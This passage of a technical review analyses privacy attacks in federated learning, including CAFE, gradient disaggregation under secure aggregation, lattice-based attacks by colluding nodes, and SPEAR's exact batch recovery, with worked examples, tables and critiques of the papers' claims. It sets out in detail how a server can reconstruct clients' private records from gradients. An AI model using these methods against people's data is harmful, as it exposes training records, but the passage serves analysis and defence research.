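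CAFE again uses an objective instead of elimination. Write vₙ for record n's row of V, ĥₙ for the current guess at its internal representation, and G for the weight gradient received for the batch. The server minimises

F₂(Ĥ) = ‖Σₙ s[n] · ĥₙvₙᵀ − G‖²

where Ĥ collects all the guesses and s[n] is 1 if record n is in the batch. The paper's second theorem guarantees that this objective, too, is strongly convex, and that the guesses converge to the true representations, under three conditions. The number of records must be smaller than the layer's width, which is its number of outputs. V must have full rank, so that no record's row is a weighted sum of other rows. And the model must again stay fixed. In the tests, 800 records and a width of 1,024 satisfy the size condition.

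CAFE doesn't need that condition, which would seem to limit it to tiny datasets. Recovery works in the example above, which has four records and a layer with a single output. The gradients of every weight and every bias are sums over records, so an attacker who knows the batch indices can separate both into per-record gradients. Each record can then be treated as a batch of one. *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) shows that, for a single record, one output with a non-zero bias gradient is enough to recover the layer's input exactly.

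The proof of the second theorem shows that full rank is not necessary there either. The matrix that describes the curvature of F₂ is the entry-by-entry product of the matrix for F₁ and VVᵀ. By a standard result on such products, F₂ is strongly convex whenever F₁ is and every record has a non-zero sensitivity at at least one output. Jin and colleagues remark that the first two steps alone recover the data from logistic regression, which has one output or one per class. Taken literally, their theorem would cover only a handful of records in that case, but the separation argument covers any number.

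A wide layer saves time once the server knows V. The weight gradient of a batch of 40 then gives 1,024 equations for every 40 unknown inputs, so the server normally needs only that batch to recover all 40 representations. Step I is the bottleneck. It also assumes that each record's gradient doesn't depend on the other records in the batch. Batch normalisation violates this assumption because its statistics come from the whole batch.

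### What a larger batch costs the attacker

Each batch gives one equation per output, so separating 800 records by this method takes at least 800 batches. That is 10 epochs with batches of 10 records, or 100 epochs with batches of 100. In general, batches of K records require at least K epochs, and the model parameters must stay the same throughout.

Larger batches also make the equations harder to solve. The proof of the first theorem gives the curvature of F₁ as a matrix which, up to a constant factor, has (N − 1)/(K − 1) on its diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues measure how steeply F₁ rises in different directions:

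- One eigenvalue is (N − 1)/(K − 1) + N − 1. It belongs to the direction in which all records' values rise together.
- The other N − 1 eigenvalues are all (N − 1)/(K − 1) − 1. They belong to changes that leave the total alone, such as raising one record's value and lowering another's by the same amount.

Dividing the large eigenvalue by the small one gives the condition number,

κ = K(N − 1)/(N − K)

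With 800 records, the condition number κ is about 42 for batches of 40 and 114 for batches of 100. The sums therefore determine the records' total much more precisely than the differences between records, which the attacker needs. Plain gradient descent must keep its steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it moves slowly along the flat ones, and the number of steps it needs grows roughly in proportion to κ. At a batch size of K = 400, κ is 799. At K = 799 it is about 638,000, so a theorem that allows any K below the number of records N guarantees recovery in cases where it would be infeasible in practice.

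Jin and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on 800 photos from Linnaeus 5, which has five classes. They fixed the number of training steps in the main comparison and the number of epochs in a second one, reported in the appendix. The table gives the PSNR in decibels and the condition number from the formula above.

| Batch size | Condition number | Batches per epoch | Fixed number of steps | 100 epochs | 350 epochs |
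|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 28.00 | 12.30 | 24.86 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 30.53 | 14.76 | 25.86 |
| 40 | 42 | 20 | 33.22 | 15.33 | 22.62 |
| 80 | 89 | 10 | 30.43 | 11.84 | 21.05 |
| 100 | 114 | 8 | 29.18 | 11.79 | 18.90 |

With a fixed number of steps, the scores did not fall as batches grew. On two other datasets, they rose when the batch size increased from 10 to 100, from 30.83 to 38.94 decibels on CIFAR-10 and from 32.60 to 47.50 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The paper concludes that batch size has "almost no influence" on the attack. But in the same number of steps, an attacker with batches of 100 sees each record ten times as often as one with batches of 10.

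The equal-epoch comparison removes this advantage, and in it large batches do slow the attack. Batches of 100 needed 350 epochs to reach about the score that batches of 40 had reached after 250. The condition number predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. It nearly triples when the batch size rises from 40 to 100, while the number of steps per epoch falls by more than half. Plain gradient descent would therefore need almost seven times as many epochs, but the tests show an increase of only about 40%. Batches of 20 also did slightly better than batches of 10, although their condition number is twice as high. The formula describes only Step I, whereas the score measures the finished image, which also depends on Steps II and III.

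A server could also avoid most of the delay by saving the sums and solving the equations directly once it has enough of them. The condition number would then affect only how strongly small errors in the sums change the result. A larger batch therefore means the attacker needs more epochs to collect enough equations, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can wait that long if the model doesn't change.

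The eigenvalues also show that the paper's error bound is too small. Jin and colleagues state that if V reproduces every batch's bias gradient with a squared error below φ, the squared error in V is at most (N/K) · φ. Their derivation ignores interactions between the errors in different records of the same batch. Including them multiplies the bound by (N − 1)/(N − K). This adds 5% for batches of 40 and 14% for batches of 100, so the tests are unaffected. But without the factor, the bound implies that recovery is possible even when K = N, where the same paper proves that separation is impossible.

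### Step III: from representations to images

In a network made only of fully connected layers, which would be usual for a table of bank customers, the attack is over after Step II. In an image network, Step III has to find images that the convolutional layers in front turn into the recovered representations. The server starts with random dummy images and labels for all N records and minimises

F₃ = α · ‖G_real − G_dummy‖² + β · TV(X̂) + γ · Σₙ s[n] · ‖ĥₙ − h(x̂ₙ)‖²

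The first term is ordinary gradient matching over all parameters for the current batch. The second is the total variation, which switches off once the images are smooth enough so that it doesn't blur them. The third pulls h(x̂ₙ), the representation that the dummy image for record n would produce, towards the one from Step II. The constants α, β and γ set the balance between the terms.

Jin and colleagues removed each component of the attack in turn to see how much it contributed. In each test, four parties each held a different part of the same 800 images and trained in batches of 40. The scores are in decibels.

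| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Linnaeus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 31.83 | 43.15 | 33.22 |
| No gradient matching | 33.93 | 31.93 | 28.62 |
| Smoothing that never switches off | 25.57 | 34.51 | 25.29 |
| No smoothing | 18.25 | 31.98 | 23.22 |
| No representation term | 12.51 | 6.34 | 12.37 |

The attack fails on every dataset without the representation term, but it still works without gradient matching and even does slightly better on CIFAR-10. CAFE's last step therefore depends far more on fitting each image to its own representation than on the gradient matching it shares with Deep Leakage from Gradients. Steps I and II have already broken the batch into individual representations by then, leaving a separate search for each image.

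The paper describes two schedules, in which the server either finishes each step before starting the next or advances all three a little after every batch. Advancing them together was faster. On CIFAR-10 it reached 27 decibels after 7,300 batches, compared with about 12,000 in sequence; on MNIST it reached 38 decibels after 6,600, compared with about 18,500; and on Linnaeus 5 it reached 30 decibels after 12,400, compared with about 52,400. Running the steps in sequence also requires deciding when to stop each one, since an imprecise V or Ĥ makes the later steps less accurate.

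### Comparison with other attacks

Jin and colleagues compared the complete attack with five alternatives, using the same network, batches of 40 and the same number of iterations:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Linnaeus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFE | 31.83 | 43.15 | 33.22 |
| Squared gradient distance (DLG) | 9.29 | 7.96 | 7.14 |
| Angle between gradients, plus smoothing | 7.38 | 7.84 | 8.31 |
| SAPAG, a distance based on a Gaussian function | 6.07 | 3.86 | 6.74 |
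| Batch normalisation statistics (from GradInversion) | 18.94 | 13.38 | 8.09 |
| Agreement between several searches (from GradInversion) | 13.63 | 9.24 | 12.32 |

The paper states that all the rival methods score below 10 decibels on all three datasets, but four of their fifteen scores in its table are above 10. The highest is 18.94 decibels on CIFAR-10, where the reconstruction is no longer pure noise. CAFE still scores almost 13 decibels higher, so the rival's squared error is about 20 times as large.

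The comparison is somewhat indirect because Jin and colleagues did not test the rival attacks as published. They replaced the objective of Step III with each rival's objective, or replaced the smoothing and representation terms with one of GradInversion's aids. GradInversion also assumes that no label repeats within a batch, which cannot hold for 40 images from five or ten classes.

Step III runs over many batches with known indices, so the rival methods apparently had the indices too, as did the version of CAFE without its representation term. None of them recovered the images well. Known indices seem to help when the attacker first uses them to solve the linear equations for the individual records, but to help little when the attacker uses them only to run gradient matching on many overlapping batches.

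With 16 parties instead of four, CAFE scored 28.39 decibels on CIFAR-10, 39.28 on MNIST and 39.85 on Linnaeus 5, so two scores fell and one rose. Adding parties in vertical learning cuts each image into more pieces but leaves the number of unknown pixels unchanged, so there is no reason to expect it to give much protection. On face photos of 32 × 32 pixels, CAFE scored above 42 decibels. The team's graphics cards limited the tests to batches of 100 and datasets of 800 images, and the attack had not begun to fail at those sizes.

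### When the model keeps learning

Both theorems assume that the model's parameters stay fixed while the server collects its sums. In real training, the parameters change after every batch. The sensitivities and representations change with them, so each equation has slightly different unknowns.

Even a modest change in the sensitivities can cause a large error in the recovered values. Suppose the first three records from the example have sensitivities of 1, 2 and 4, and the server receives the sums 3 and 6 as before. Training then shrinks all sensitivities by 20% before the batch with records 1 and 3 arrives, so its sum is 4 instead of 5. Solving the three equations gives 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the first record's value is half the original 1.

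How far the parameters move depends largely on the learning rate, the step size of the training. Jin and colleagues ran the attack during training at three learning rates for each dataset:

| Dataset | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.24 (at 0.0001) | 27.62 (at 0.0005) | 25.22 (at 0.001) |
| MNIST | 31.82 (at 0.0001) | 28.42 (at 0.0005) | 23.60 (at 0.001) |
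| Linnaeus 5 | 30.74 (at 0.000001) | 21.45 (at 0.00005) | 20.68 (at 0.0001) |

The PSNR fell each time the learning rate rose, and the paper suggests a higher rate as a defence. But these results don't include the models' accuracy, so we can't tell whether the models were learning anything useful at the rates where the attack worked best.

In a separate run on MNIST, the parties trained on 800 images using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.000001, a thousandth of Adam's usual default. After 20,000 steps, the model classified 68% of 100 test images correctly and the attack scored 20.72 decibels, a typical pixel error of about 9% of the full range. The attack's score did not rise steadily during training. It was 18.07 decibels after 6,000 steps, when accuracy was 54%, and 16.86 after 15,000.

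Jin and colleagues take this as proof that CAFE works while a model converges. The run shows that some leakage and some learning can happen together, but 68% accuracy after 1,000 epochs (20,000 batches of 40) is poor for MNIST, even with only 800 training digits. Someone who wanted a good classifier would have used a higher learning rate and finished much sooner. The run is also hard to reconcile with the table above, where a rate a hundred times as high gave 31.82 decibels on the same dataset. A different optimiser may explain the discrepancy. Adam moves most parameters by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small the gradient, whereas plain gradient descent multiplies the rate by the gradient and may barely move them.

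Waiting until the model has nearly stopped changing doesn't solve the attacker's problem either. By then the model fits most records well, so their sensitivities are close to zero, and Step II divides by these sensitivities. If all sensitivities shrink to a tenth while the fitting errors stay the same, the paper's Step II bound on the squared error of the representations grows a hundredfold.

*CENSOR* (2025) tested five other gradient inversion attacks and concluded that the threat lies mostly in the first few epochs of training. CAFE would also benefit from the large sensitivities in those epochs, but it needs far more than a few epochs. With batches of 40 Linnaeus 5 photos, it had reached only 15.33 decibels after 100 epochs. The strongest results come from an unconverged model that stays fixed for thousands of batches. Ordinary training doesn't provide these conditions, because the model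 changes quickly while the sensitivities are large, and they are small by the time it is stable.

### What the server has to control

A server could create this combination by sending out the same parameters every time. In the paper's algorithms for the main tests, the server does this by broadcasting the model before each batch and never updating it. Jin and colleagues describe their attacker as honest-but-curious, but a server that runs thousands of training steps without updating the model has departed from the protocol. The parties could easily notice this by comparing the model they receive with the previous one. Strictly speaking, only the tests with a learning model fit the honest-but-curious description, and their scores are mostly lower.

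A server willing to cheat could also do better than CAFE, which draws its batches at random. The paper notes that assigning the indices lets the server control which records enter a batch. Suppose the server wants the gradients of 41 particular customers and the batch size is 40. It can request 41 batches, each leaving out a different one of these customers. Every customer then appears in 40 batches, so adding up the batches' summed gradients and dividing by 40 gives the total for the group. Subtracting the sum for the batch without Chloe leaves Chloe's gradient. This takes 41 steps with a fixed model instead of at least 800, but it would be conspicuous because the same 41 identifiers would keep recurring.

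More fundamentally, CAFE requires the server to receive the parameter gradients. The server doesn't receive them in the baseline protocol of Liu and colleagues, so it has no bias gradients to separate and CAFE can't begin. Protocols that exchange embeddings also leak information, but an attacker must work from something other than parameter gradients.

Later papers often omit this condition when they cite the result. *Images in Motion?* (2025), which studies gradient inversion on video, cites CAFE as showing that vertical learning "is particularly vulnerable" because the server often knows the batch indices. But CAFE's attack also requires that the server see the parameter gradients and that the model hardly change while the server collects them.

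Some later experiments labelled CAFE don't test the separation of batches either. *FedPass* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a defence for vertical learning, uses a protocol in which each feature party sends the label party one embedding per record, so the attacker has no batch sum to separate. The attacker also knows the feature party's model, and the paper's privacy analysis equates the attack with CAFE's "model inversion step", the search for an input that produces a known output. Such tests are informative about Step III, but they can't confirm that known indices let a server separate large batches in other systems.

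The evidence for the complete attack therefore still rests mainly on the original paper and its small image datasets. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (2024) adds that CAFE's success depends on the model's architecture and weight initialisation. The algebra explains part of this. For example, if the last layer's weights start at zero, no change in an earlier layer affects the loss, so every sensitivity there is zero and the first gradients reveal nothing about the records' representations. If convolutional layers discard detail before the first fully connected layer, as pooling layers do when they shrink an image, several images can share one representation. Step III then cannot determine which of them was in the dataset, even with a perfect result from Step II.

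## Separating the summed updates of many clients in horizontal learning

CAFE's server can separate the records in a batch because it knows which records each sum contains. In horizontal learning with secure aggregation, the server receives sums of client updates and usually knows which clients each sum includes. If each client's update stays nearly the same from round to round, the server can separate the updates with the same algebra.

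### What secure aggregation hides

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed their protocol at Google for phones. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 2, 5 and 1 for some parameter. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 17, and B and C on 23. A sends 2 + 40 + 17 = 59, B sends 5 − 40 + 23 = −12, and C sends 1 − 17 − 23 = −39. The three messages add up to 8, the true total. (Real clients do this for every parameter and wrap the numbers around at a fixed maximum, so that each message on its own looks completely random.)

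Phones often lose their connection. If C disconnects before sending its message, the other two messages add up to 47 instead of 7, because the masks 17 and 23 no longer cancel. The clients therefore give each other encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that enough of the remaining clients can help the server remove C's masks. But if C's message is only late, the server could then unmask it. To prevent this, every client adds a second mask of its own. The remaining clients help the server remove either a client's shared masks or its second mask, never both. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

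The server learns nothing about the updates except what it can infer from their sum. But it has to know which clients dropped out to remove the right masks, so it also knows which clients are in the sum. Recent designs work similarly. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), the server rebuilds the key of each client that dropped out, and in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), public random numbers determine which clients take part.

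These guarantees cover each round separately. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) includes a proof that, over many rounds, the servers learn nothing beyond each round's sum, but the proof doesn't address what someone can work out by combining the sums.

Some protocols also have flaws of their own. Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* that the MicroSecAgg protocol reuses each client's mask in every round, so subtracting one of a client's messages from another reveals how its update changed. Using a new mask each round fixes this, but it does not protect against the attacks below, which use only correctly computed sums.

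### When the server knows who took part

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of three rounds, the first with clients A and B, the second with B and C, and the third with A and C. If the clients' updates don't change between rounds, the server can solve for all three updates, as with overlapping batches. The server can isolate a single client's update with only two rounds, one with A, B and C and one with just A and B.

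Selecting clients at random doesn't prevent the server from separating their updates. So and colleagues prove that if the server picks a fixed share of N clients at random each round, N rounds are almost certainly enough to recover every client's contribution. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as N grows. The proof again assumes that each client's contribution stays the same from round to round.

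They also tested a model that was still training but had nearly converged, with 40 clients, 8 of them in each round. From 40 rounds of sums, the server estimated each client's local model with an average squared error of 0.17% of the model's squared size, or roughly 4% of its size. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because near convergence all the local models are close to the global one. The attacker needs the small difference between a local model and the global one, which could well be smaller than the 4% error.

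Separation is also harder with more clients. Bonawitz and colleagues consider 10 million phones, with 10,000 taking part in each round. A server that selects phones at random would need at least 10 million rounds to separate all their updates. The danger is therefore greater for a model trained by a few dozen hospitals than for one trained by millions of phone keyboards.

### Gradient disaggregation

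Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, consider an attacker who has the sums but no list of participants. This could be someone with access to a company's stored training data. Take the same three clients, with the values 2, 5 and 1, over four rounds:

| Round | Clients (unknown to the attacker) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 7 |
| 2 | B, C | 6 |
| 3 | A, C | 3 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 8 |

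The first three sums add up to 16, twice the fourth. This could be a coincidence for one parameter, but the attacker finds the same relation for every parameter in the model. Unless the clients' updates are related, each client's attendance must follow the same rule. If 1 means present and 0 means absent, a client's first three entries must add up to twice its fourth. Only three patterns fit for a client that was present at least once: 1011, 1101 and 0111. These are the attendance records of A, B and C. The attacker can now subtract round 2 from round 4 to get A's value of 2, and find the others the same way.

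In general, let S be the table of sums, with one row per round and one column per parameter, and U the table of individual updates, with one row per client. Then

S = P · U

where P is the participation matrix, which has a row for each round, a column for each client, and a 1 wherever the client took part. The attacker first finds all the combinations z of rounds whose sums cancel, meaning zᵀS = 0. Each column p of P must then satisfy zᵀp = 0 for every such z. Once P is complete, ordinary least squares gives U.

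Finding the columns is hard because each could be any of 2²⁰⁰ attendance patterns over 200 rounds. According to Lam and colleagues, an earlier method without side information could handle only about 30 rounds. The patterns also don't show which client they belong to. Lam and colleagues solve both problems with device logs, which Google's system collects to check that training doesn't drain batteries. They assume these logs show how often each device trained in every block of ten rounds. If a phone trained once in ten rounds, there are 10 possible patterns for that block instead of 1,024. In the small example, a phone that trained twice in rounds 1 and 2 can only be B. A standard optimisation program then searches for each client's column separately.

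With artificial updates that never changed and 10% of clients in each round, this method recovered the whole matrix for 1,024 clients from 2,048 rounds. It can't work with fewer rounds than clients. When 20% took part, it recovered only 2% of the matrix within the limit of ten minutes per client, though 5,120 rounds and an hour per client raised this to 100%. When 40% took part, it recovered nothing even with the extra rounds and time. Less frequent logs also made the search harder. With counts for every 20 rounds instead of every 10, it recovered 23% of the matrix from 2,048 rounds and 91% from 4,096.

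### Updates that change

A client's update varies between rounds, even if the server keeps the model fixed, because the client goes through its data in random order. Lam and colleagues treat this variation as noise, look for the participation patterns that come closest to satisfying the equations, and recover each client's average update. In tests with 100 clients, 200 rounds and a fixed model, they recovered the participation matrix exactly in 112 of 126 settings. Most failures occurred when clients trained on a random 90% of their data each round, and in the worst of these cases only 6% of the matrix was correct.

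A server that keeps the model fixed, as in CAFE's main tests, is a manipulating attacker. Lam and colleagues also tested an honest-but-curious server, whose model learned from the updates at a low learning rate of 0.001. The results depended almost entirely on how many local steps each client took per round. The attack recovered the whole matrix with up to 16 steps, 30% to 52% of it with 32 steps, and nothing with 64 or more. At a learning rate of 0.01, it usually failed. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, likewise concludes that the attack works best with a fixed model and becomes harder when the server follows the protocol.

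Lam and colleagues suggest collecting fewer device logs or adding noise to them. This would hinder an attacker who has only the sums, but not a server that knows the participants because it runs the protocol. Such a server can skip the search and apply least squares directly.

### From one client's update to its records

The attacker uses the participation matrix to separate clients' updates, just as CAFE uses its list of batch indices to separate records. Each recovered update still combines all the records that the client used, so the attacker has to invert it, for example by gradient matching.

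When each client had just one image, separating the summed updates undid the protection that summing gave. Lam and colleagues recovered an image at 36.5 decibels from one client's gradient, but at only 18.8 from the sum of two clients' gradients, 13.9 from four and 6.1 from 32. Exact disaggregation brought the score back to 36.5. In a harder test, 100 clients each trained for four epochs on 64 images. The closest reconstruction from a disaggregated update scored 18.6 decibels, and researchers disagree over whether a score of about that level means an image has leaked.

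An attacker may learn something sensitive about a client's data without recovering the records. In another experiment, Lam and colleagues used the separated updates to detect whether a particular client's photos included many people of a specific race. The same test quickly became unreliable on updates summed over many clients.

### Colluding neighbours in a decentralised network

Some systems have no server. Each participant, or node, averages its model with its neighbours' models and uses secure aggregation to hide the individual models. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) showed that several honest-but-curious nodes can break this protection by comparing their averages. The attack doesn't require updates to stay constant over time, because the averages come from the same round.

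If a colluding node has only one honest neighbour, the colluding nodes can subtract everything else from that node's average to obtain the neighbour's model. Otherwise, they have several averages of the same honest models, mixed in unknown proportions. The weights in these averages are simple fractions such as 1/5 or 2/5, so multiplying by a common denominator turns them into small whole numbers.

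Yu and colleagues find these numbers with lattice reduction. A lattice is the set of all vectors made by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some starting vectors, and reduction algorithms search it for short vectors. As in gradient disaggregation, the attackers first look for combinations of their observations that add up to zero in every parameter. These combinations define a lattice that contains the true weights. The weights are small whole numbers, so the vectors they form are among the shortest in the lattice.

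A unique solution requires at least as many independent observations as there are honest models to separate, so the colluding nodes must have sufficiently different neighbours. If every node is connected to every other node with equal weights, they all receive the same average, and adding colluders doesn't help. Even with enough observations, the search also returns false candidates. The attackers can rule out many of these if they know who their neighbours are, or at least how many they have.

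In networks of 10 nodes and 20 connections, with six nodes colluding, the search found all the true weights in 98% of trials, among about 1,500 candidate vectors on average. The attack failed in one of the first ten networks, which Yu and colleagues list in detail. In the other nine, attackers who knew their neighbours' identities were left with 1 to 100 possible solutions, while those who knew nothing about their neighbours had 22,000 to 11.6 million. With seven colluders, knowing the identities gave a unique solution in seven of nine successful cases. Six or seven colluders out of ten is a very high share, and in random networks the attack could not reach most honest nodes until roughly half the nodes were colluding.

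False solutions can still expose people's data, because they are often wrong about only some of the nodes. In one test on real tweets, the attackers were left with 30 possible solutions for four honest nodes, and all 30 contained the tweet "Where are all the banana slugs?" word for word. The true solution recovered the numerical inputs of all four nodes exactly, although converting them back to text garbled some of the words. With photos, several false solutions also gave images close to the originals.

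The tweets were easy to recover because each node trained a logistic regression on a single record, so dividing the gradients was enough. For photos in batches of one to eight, three gradient matching attacks scored between 15.6 and 19.6 decibels on the recovered updates, within half a decibel of their scores on the true ones. The separation therefore adds almost no error, and the quality depends on the inversion that follows. The separation attack yields exact updates only in the first round, when all nodes start from the same known model. In later rounds it recovers the nodes' models, but not how much of each model comes from the latest step. It may also recover an update without identifying the node it belongs to.

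### Keeping clients together

So and colleagues defend against separation over many rounds by dividing the clients into fixed groups of T, whose members either all take part in a round or all stay out. Suppose eight clients form four pairs, and two pairs take part in each round. However the server combines the sums, both members of a pair have the same weight, so the server can learn the pair's total but not the individual updates, no matter how many rounds it observes. So and colleagues also prove that any selection scheme with this guarantee must use such groups.

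The drawback is that one missing client makes the whole group unavailable. If each client is absent with probability p, a group of T clients is complete with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, and the server skips the round when too few groups are complete. So et al. tested 120 clients with 12 per round. The second column of the table applies their formula with p = 0.3, roughly the average in their tests. The other columns give the measured accuracy. "Uneven" means that each client's private data had only one label.

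| Group size T | Rounds that go ahead | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | MNIST, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no groups) | almost 100% | 65.06% | 47.89% | 94.04% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 64.80% | 47.21% | 94.16% |
| 4 | 99% | 64.95% | 47.00% | 92.51% |
| 6 | 70% | 65.01% | 46.35% | 89.88% |
| 12 | 13% | 55.70% | 37.74% | 75.26% |

Groups of three or four reduce accuracy only slightly, while groups of 12 reduce it a lot. So and colleagues stress that their scheme beats plain random selection on uneven data. But the version in the first row, which has no groups but also favours clients who have taken part less often, matches or beats the grouped versions in most cases. The improvement therefore seems to come from balancing participation, not from the groups.

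Small groups also offer limited protection, because the server may still obtain the total for each group. In the single-image test by Lam and colleagues, the sum of two clients' updates was enough for a reconstruction at 18.8 decibels. The guarantee holds only if the server, which selects the groups, is honest-but-curious and clients drop out only before the selection. If a phone loses its connection later in the round, standard secure aggregation returns the sum of the remaining clients' updates. Comparing that sum with the sum from a round in which the same group was complete could isolate the missing client's update.

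## Exact recovery of whole batches from a single horizontal gradient

CAFE and gradient disaggregation need many rounds of training, because each round gives the attacker only one more group of records or clients. In horizontal learning, a server can sometimes recover a whole batch from one gradient if the model begins with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU. The gradients for each neuron in that layer are sums over only the records that activate it, meaning those that give it a positive value. A layer with 1,000 neurons therefore gives the server 1,000 sums over different subsets of the batch. The client doesn't tell the server which records are in each subset, but the server can often work this out and then compute the records exactly, apart from rounding errors.

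### Records that activate a neuron alone

If only one record in a batch activates a neuron, the server can recover that record by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, but geometry limits how many records it can isolate this way. With two features, each record is a point on a plane, and a neuron's weights and bias define a straight line. Records on one side of the line activate the neuron, so the line must separate a record from all the others to isolate it.

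The four bank customers' card purchases and refunds are (14, 1) for Ana, (41, 2) for Ben, (67, 19) for Chloe and (9, 0) for Dev. Ana's point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so it is a weighted average of them, with about 88% of the weight on Dev, 7.5% on Ben and 4.5% on Chloe. Before ReLU, a neuron's value for Ana is the same average of its values for the others. That average can't be positive unless at least one of the others' values is positive, so no choice of the neuron's weights makes it activate for Ana alone.

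Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, turn this into a general limit. The records that a server can isolate are at most the corners of the batch's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every record. For n random records with d features, the expected number of corners grows no faster than the following, up to a constant factor:

| Records drawn evenly from | Any number of features | Two features |
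|---|---|---|
| A ball | n^((d−1)/(d+1)) | n^(1/3) |
| A cube | (log n)^(d−1) | log n |
| A normal distribution (not evenly) | (log n)^((d−1)/2) | √(log n) |

With two features and records drawn from a ball, making the batch a thousand times as large raises the limit only tenfold. The limit loosens quickly as features are added. If the bank adds account balances as a third feature, the four customers become the corners of a tetrahedron, and a suitable neuron could isolate any one of them.

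The theorem only partly explains results on real data. Diana and colleagues tested an earlier attack by Boenisch and colleagues, in which the server manipulates the model so that more neurons isolate a record. On HARUS, a table of smartphone motion data, the attack recovered only 2.2% of 4,096 records after 50 rounds, even though the formulas allow almost every record to be a corner when the data has 561 features, as HARUS does. One possible reason, suggested by Diana and colleagues, is that real data often lies close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. The earlier attack also places its boundaries at random, so they may rarely cut off exactly one record even if a suitable boundary exists.

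### SPEAR and the zeros left by ReLU

A server can also use neurons that several records activate. Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, presented the first attack that recovers whole batches exactly for an honest-but-curious server. Let X be the table of records, with one row per record, and D the table of sensitivities, with one row per neuron and one column per record. The weight gradient of the layer is then

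G = D · X

The server has only G. The rank of G, which is the largest number of its rows of which none is a sum of multiples of the others, normally equals the number of records, so the server can compute the batch size from G. Standard methods also split G into a product L · R, where L has one column per record. There are infinitely many such splits, because L · Q and Q⁻¹ · R have the same product for any invertible matrix Q. To recover the table of records, which is Q⁻¹ · R, the server needs to find the Q that makes L · Q equal to D.

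In an untrained network, each record activates only about half the neurons, so about half the entries in its column of D are zero. The server therefore looks for linear combinations of L's columns that have this many zeros. To find one, it picks neurons at random, one fewer than the number of records, and computes the combination that is zero at all of them.

Suppose there are three records, A, B and C, and six neurons. The server can't see the records' columns, but it can form any mixture of them.

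| Neuron | A | B | C | Mixture that is zero at neurons 1 and 2 | Mixture that is zero at neurons 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −13 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | −13 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Record A activates neither neuron 1 nor neuron 2, so the first choice yields A's column, which has a third zero at neuron 5. The second choice yields a blend of all three records with no further zeros, so the server discards it. Every neuron in this table is activated by at least two records, so an attack that relies on isolated records would recover nothing.

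Once the server has a column for every record, it can determine the scale of each column from the bias gradient, which is the sum of the columns. It can then check the result by running the recovered records through the first layer. Each record should activate exactly the neurons where its column is not zero.

With batches of 20 images and a network of 200 neurons per layer, SPEAR recovered 99 of 100 batches on every image dataset tested, including photos of 720 × 720 pixels, and took under three minutes per batch. On ImageNet photos, it scored 124 decibels, compared with 19.6 for the gradient matching attack of Geiping and colleagues, even though that attack was given the labels as well as the gradient.

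Finding the right neurons is difficult because the chance that a random choice works roughly halves with each additional record. According to the formula in *SPEAR*, the server needs about 180,000 tries for 16 records and about 10 billion for 32. The practical limit was about 25 records. With 200 neurons and a cap of two billion tries, the success rate fell from 99% at 20 records to 63% at 24. SPEAR recovered six of ten batches of 100 records when it used a rough reconstruction from gradient matching to estimate which neurons each record leaves inactive.

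The batch must also be no larger than either the number of features or the number of neurons. This hardly matters for photos, which have thousands of pixels, but the method could recover at most four records from a bank with four features per customer.

### Larger batches with dictionary learning

*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the random choices with a search. Recovering a table with many zeros from mixtures of its columns is a known problem called sparsely-used dictionary learning. SPEAR++ starts from a random mixture q of fixed length and adjusts it to lower the sum of the absolute values in L · q, because the number of zeros jumps as the mixture changes and is hard to optimise directly. The search usually reaches a low point where many entries of L · q are zero. Each low point gives a candidate for one record's column, and the server repeats the search from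 up to a million starting points.

| Neurons per layer | Records in the batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A simpler optimiser raised the last figure to 77%, so the limit for 4,000 neurons is probably above 210 records. The largest batch the attack can handle grows almost in proportion to the layer's width. A wider layer therefore makes the model more vulnerable, because it gives the server more sums over the same records.

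Both attacks also work on clients that take several local steps, whereas gradient matching failed after about four. Every step uses records from the same table X, so the total change in the client's weights is still a table of sensitivities multiplied by X. The weights shift between steps, but the zeros mostly stay in the same places. After 50 local epochs, SPEAR recovered the 20-image sets of 90 out of 100 clients. SPEAR++ recovered 92% of 150-image sets after 15 epochs in small batches, counting any result above 25 decibels as a success. With several steps, however, the limit applies to all the records a client used rather than to those in one small batch. A client that goes through 5,000 records before replying is far outside the tested range.

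### The cascading attack

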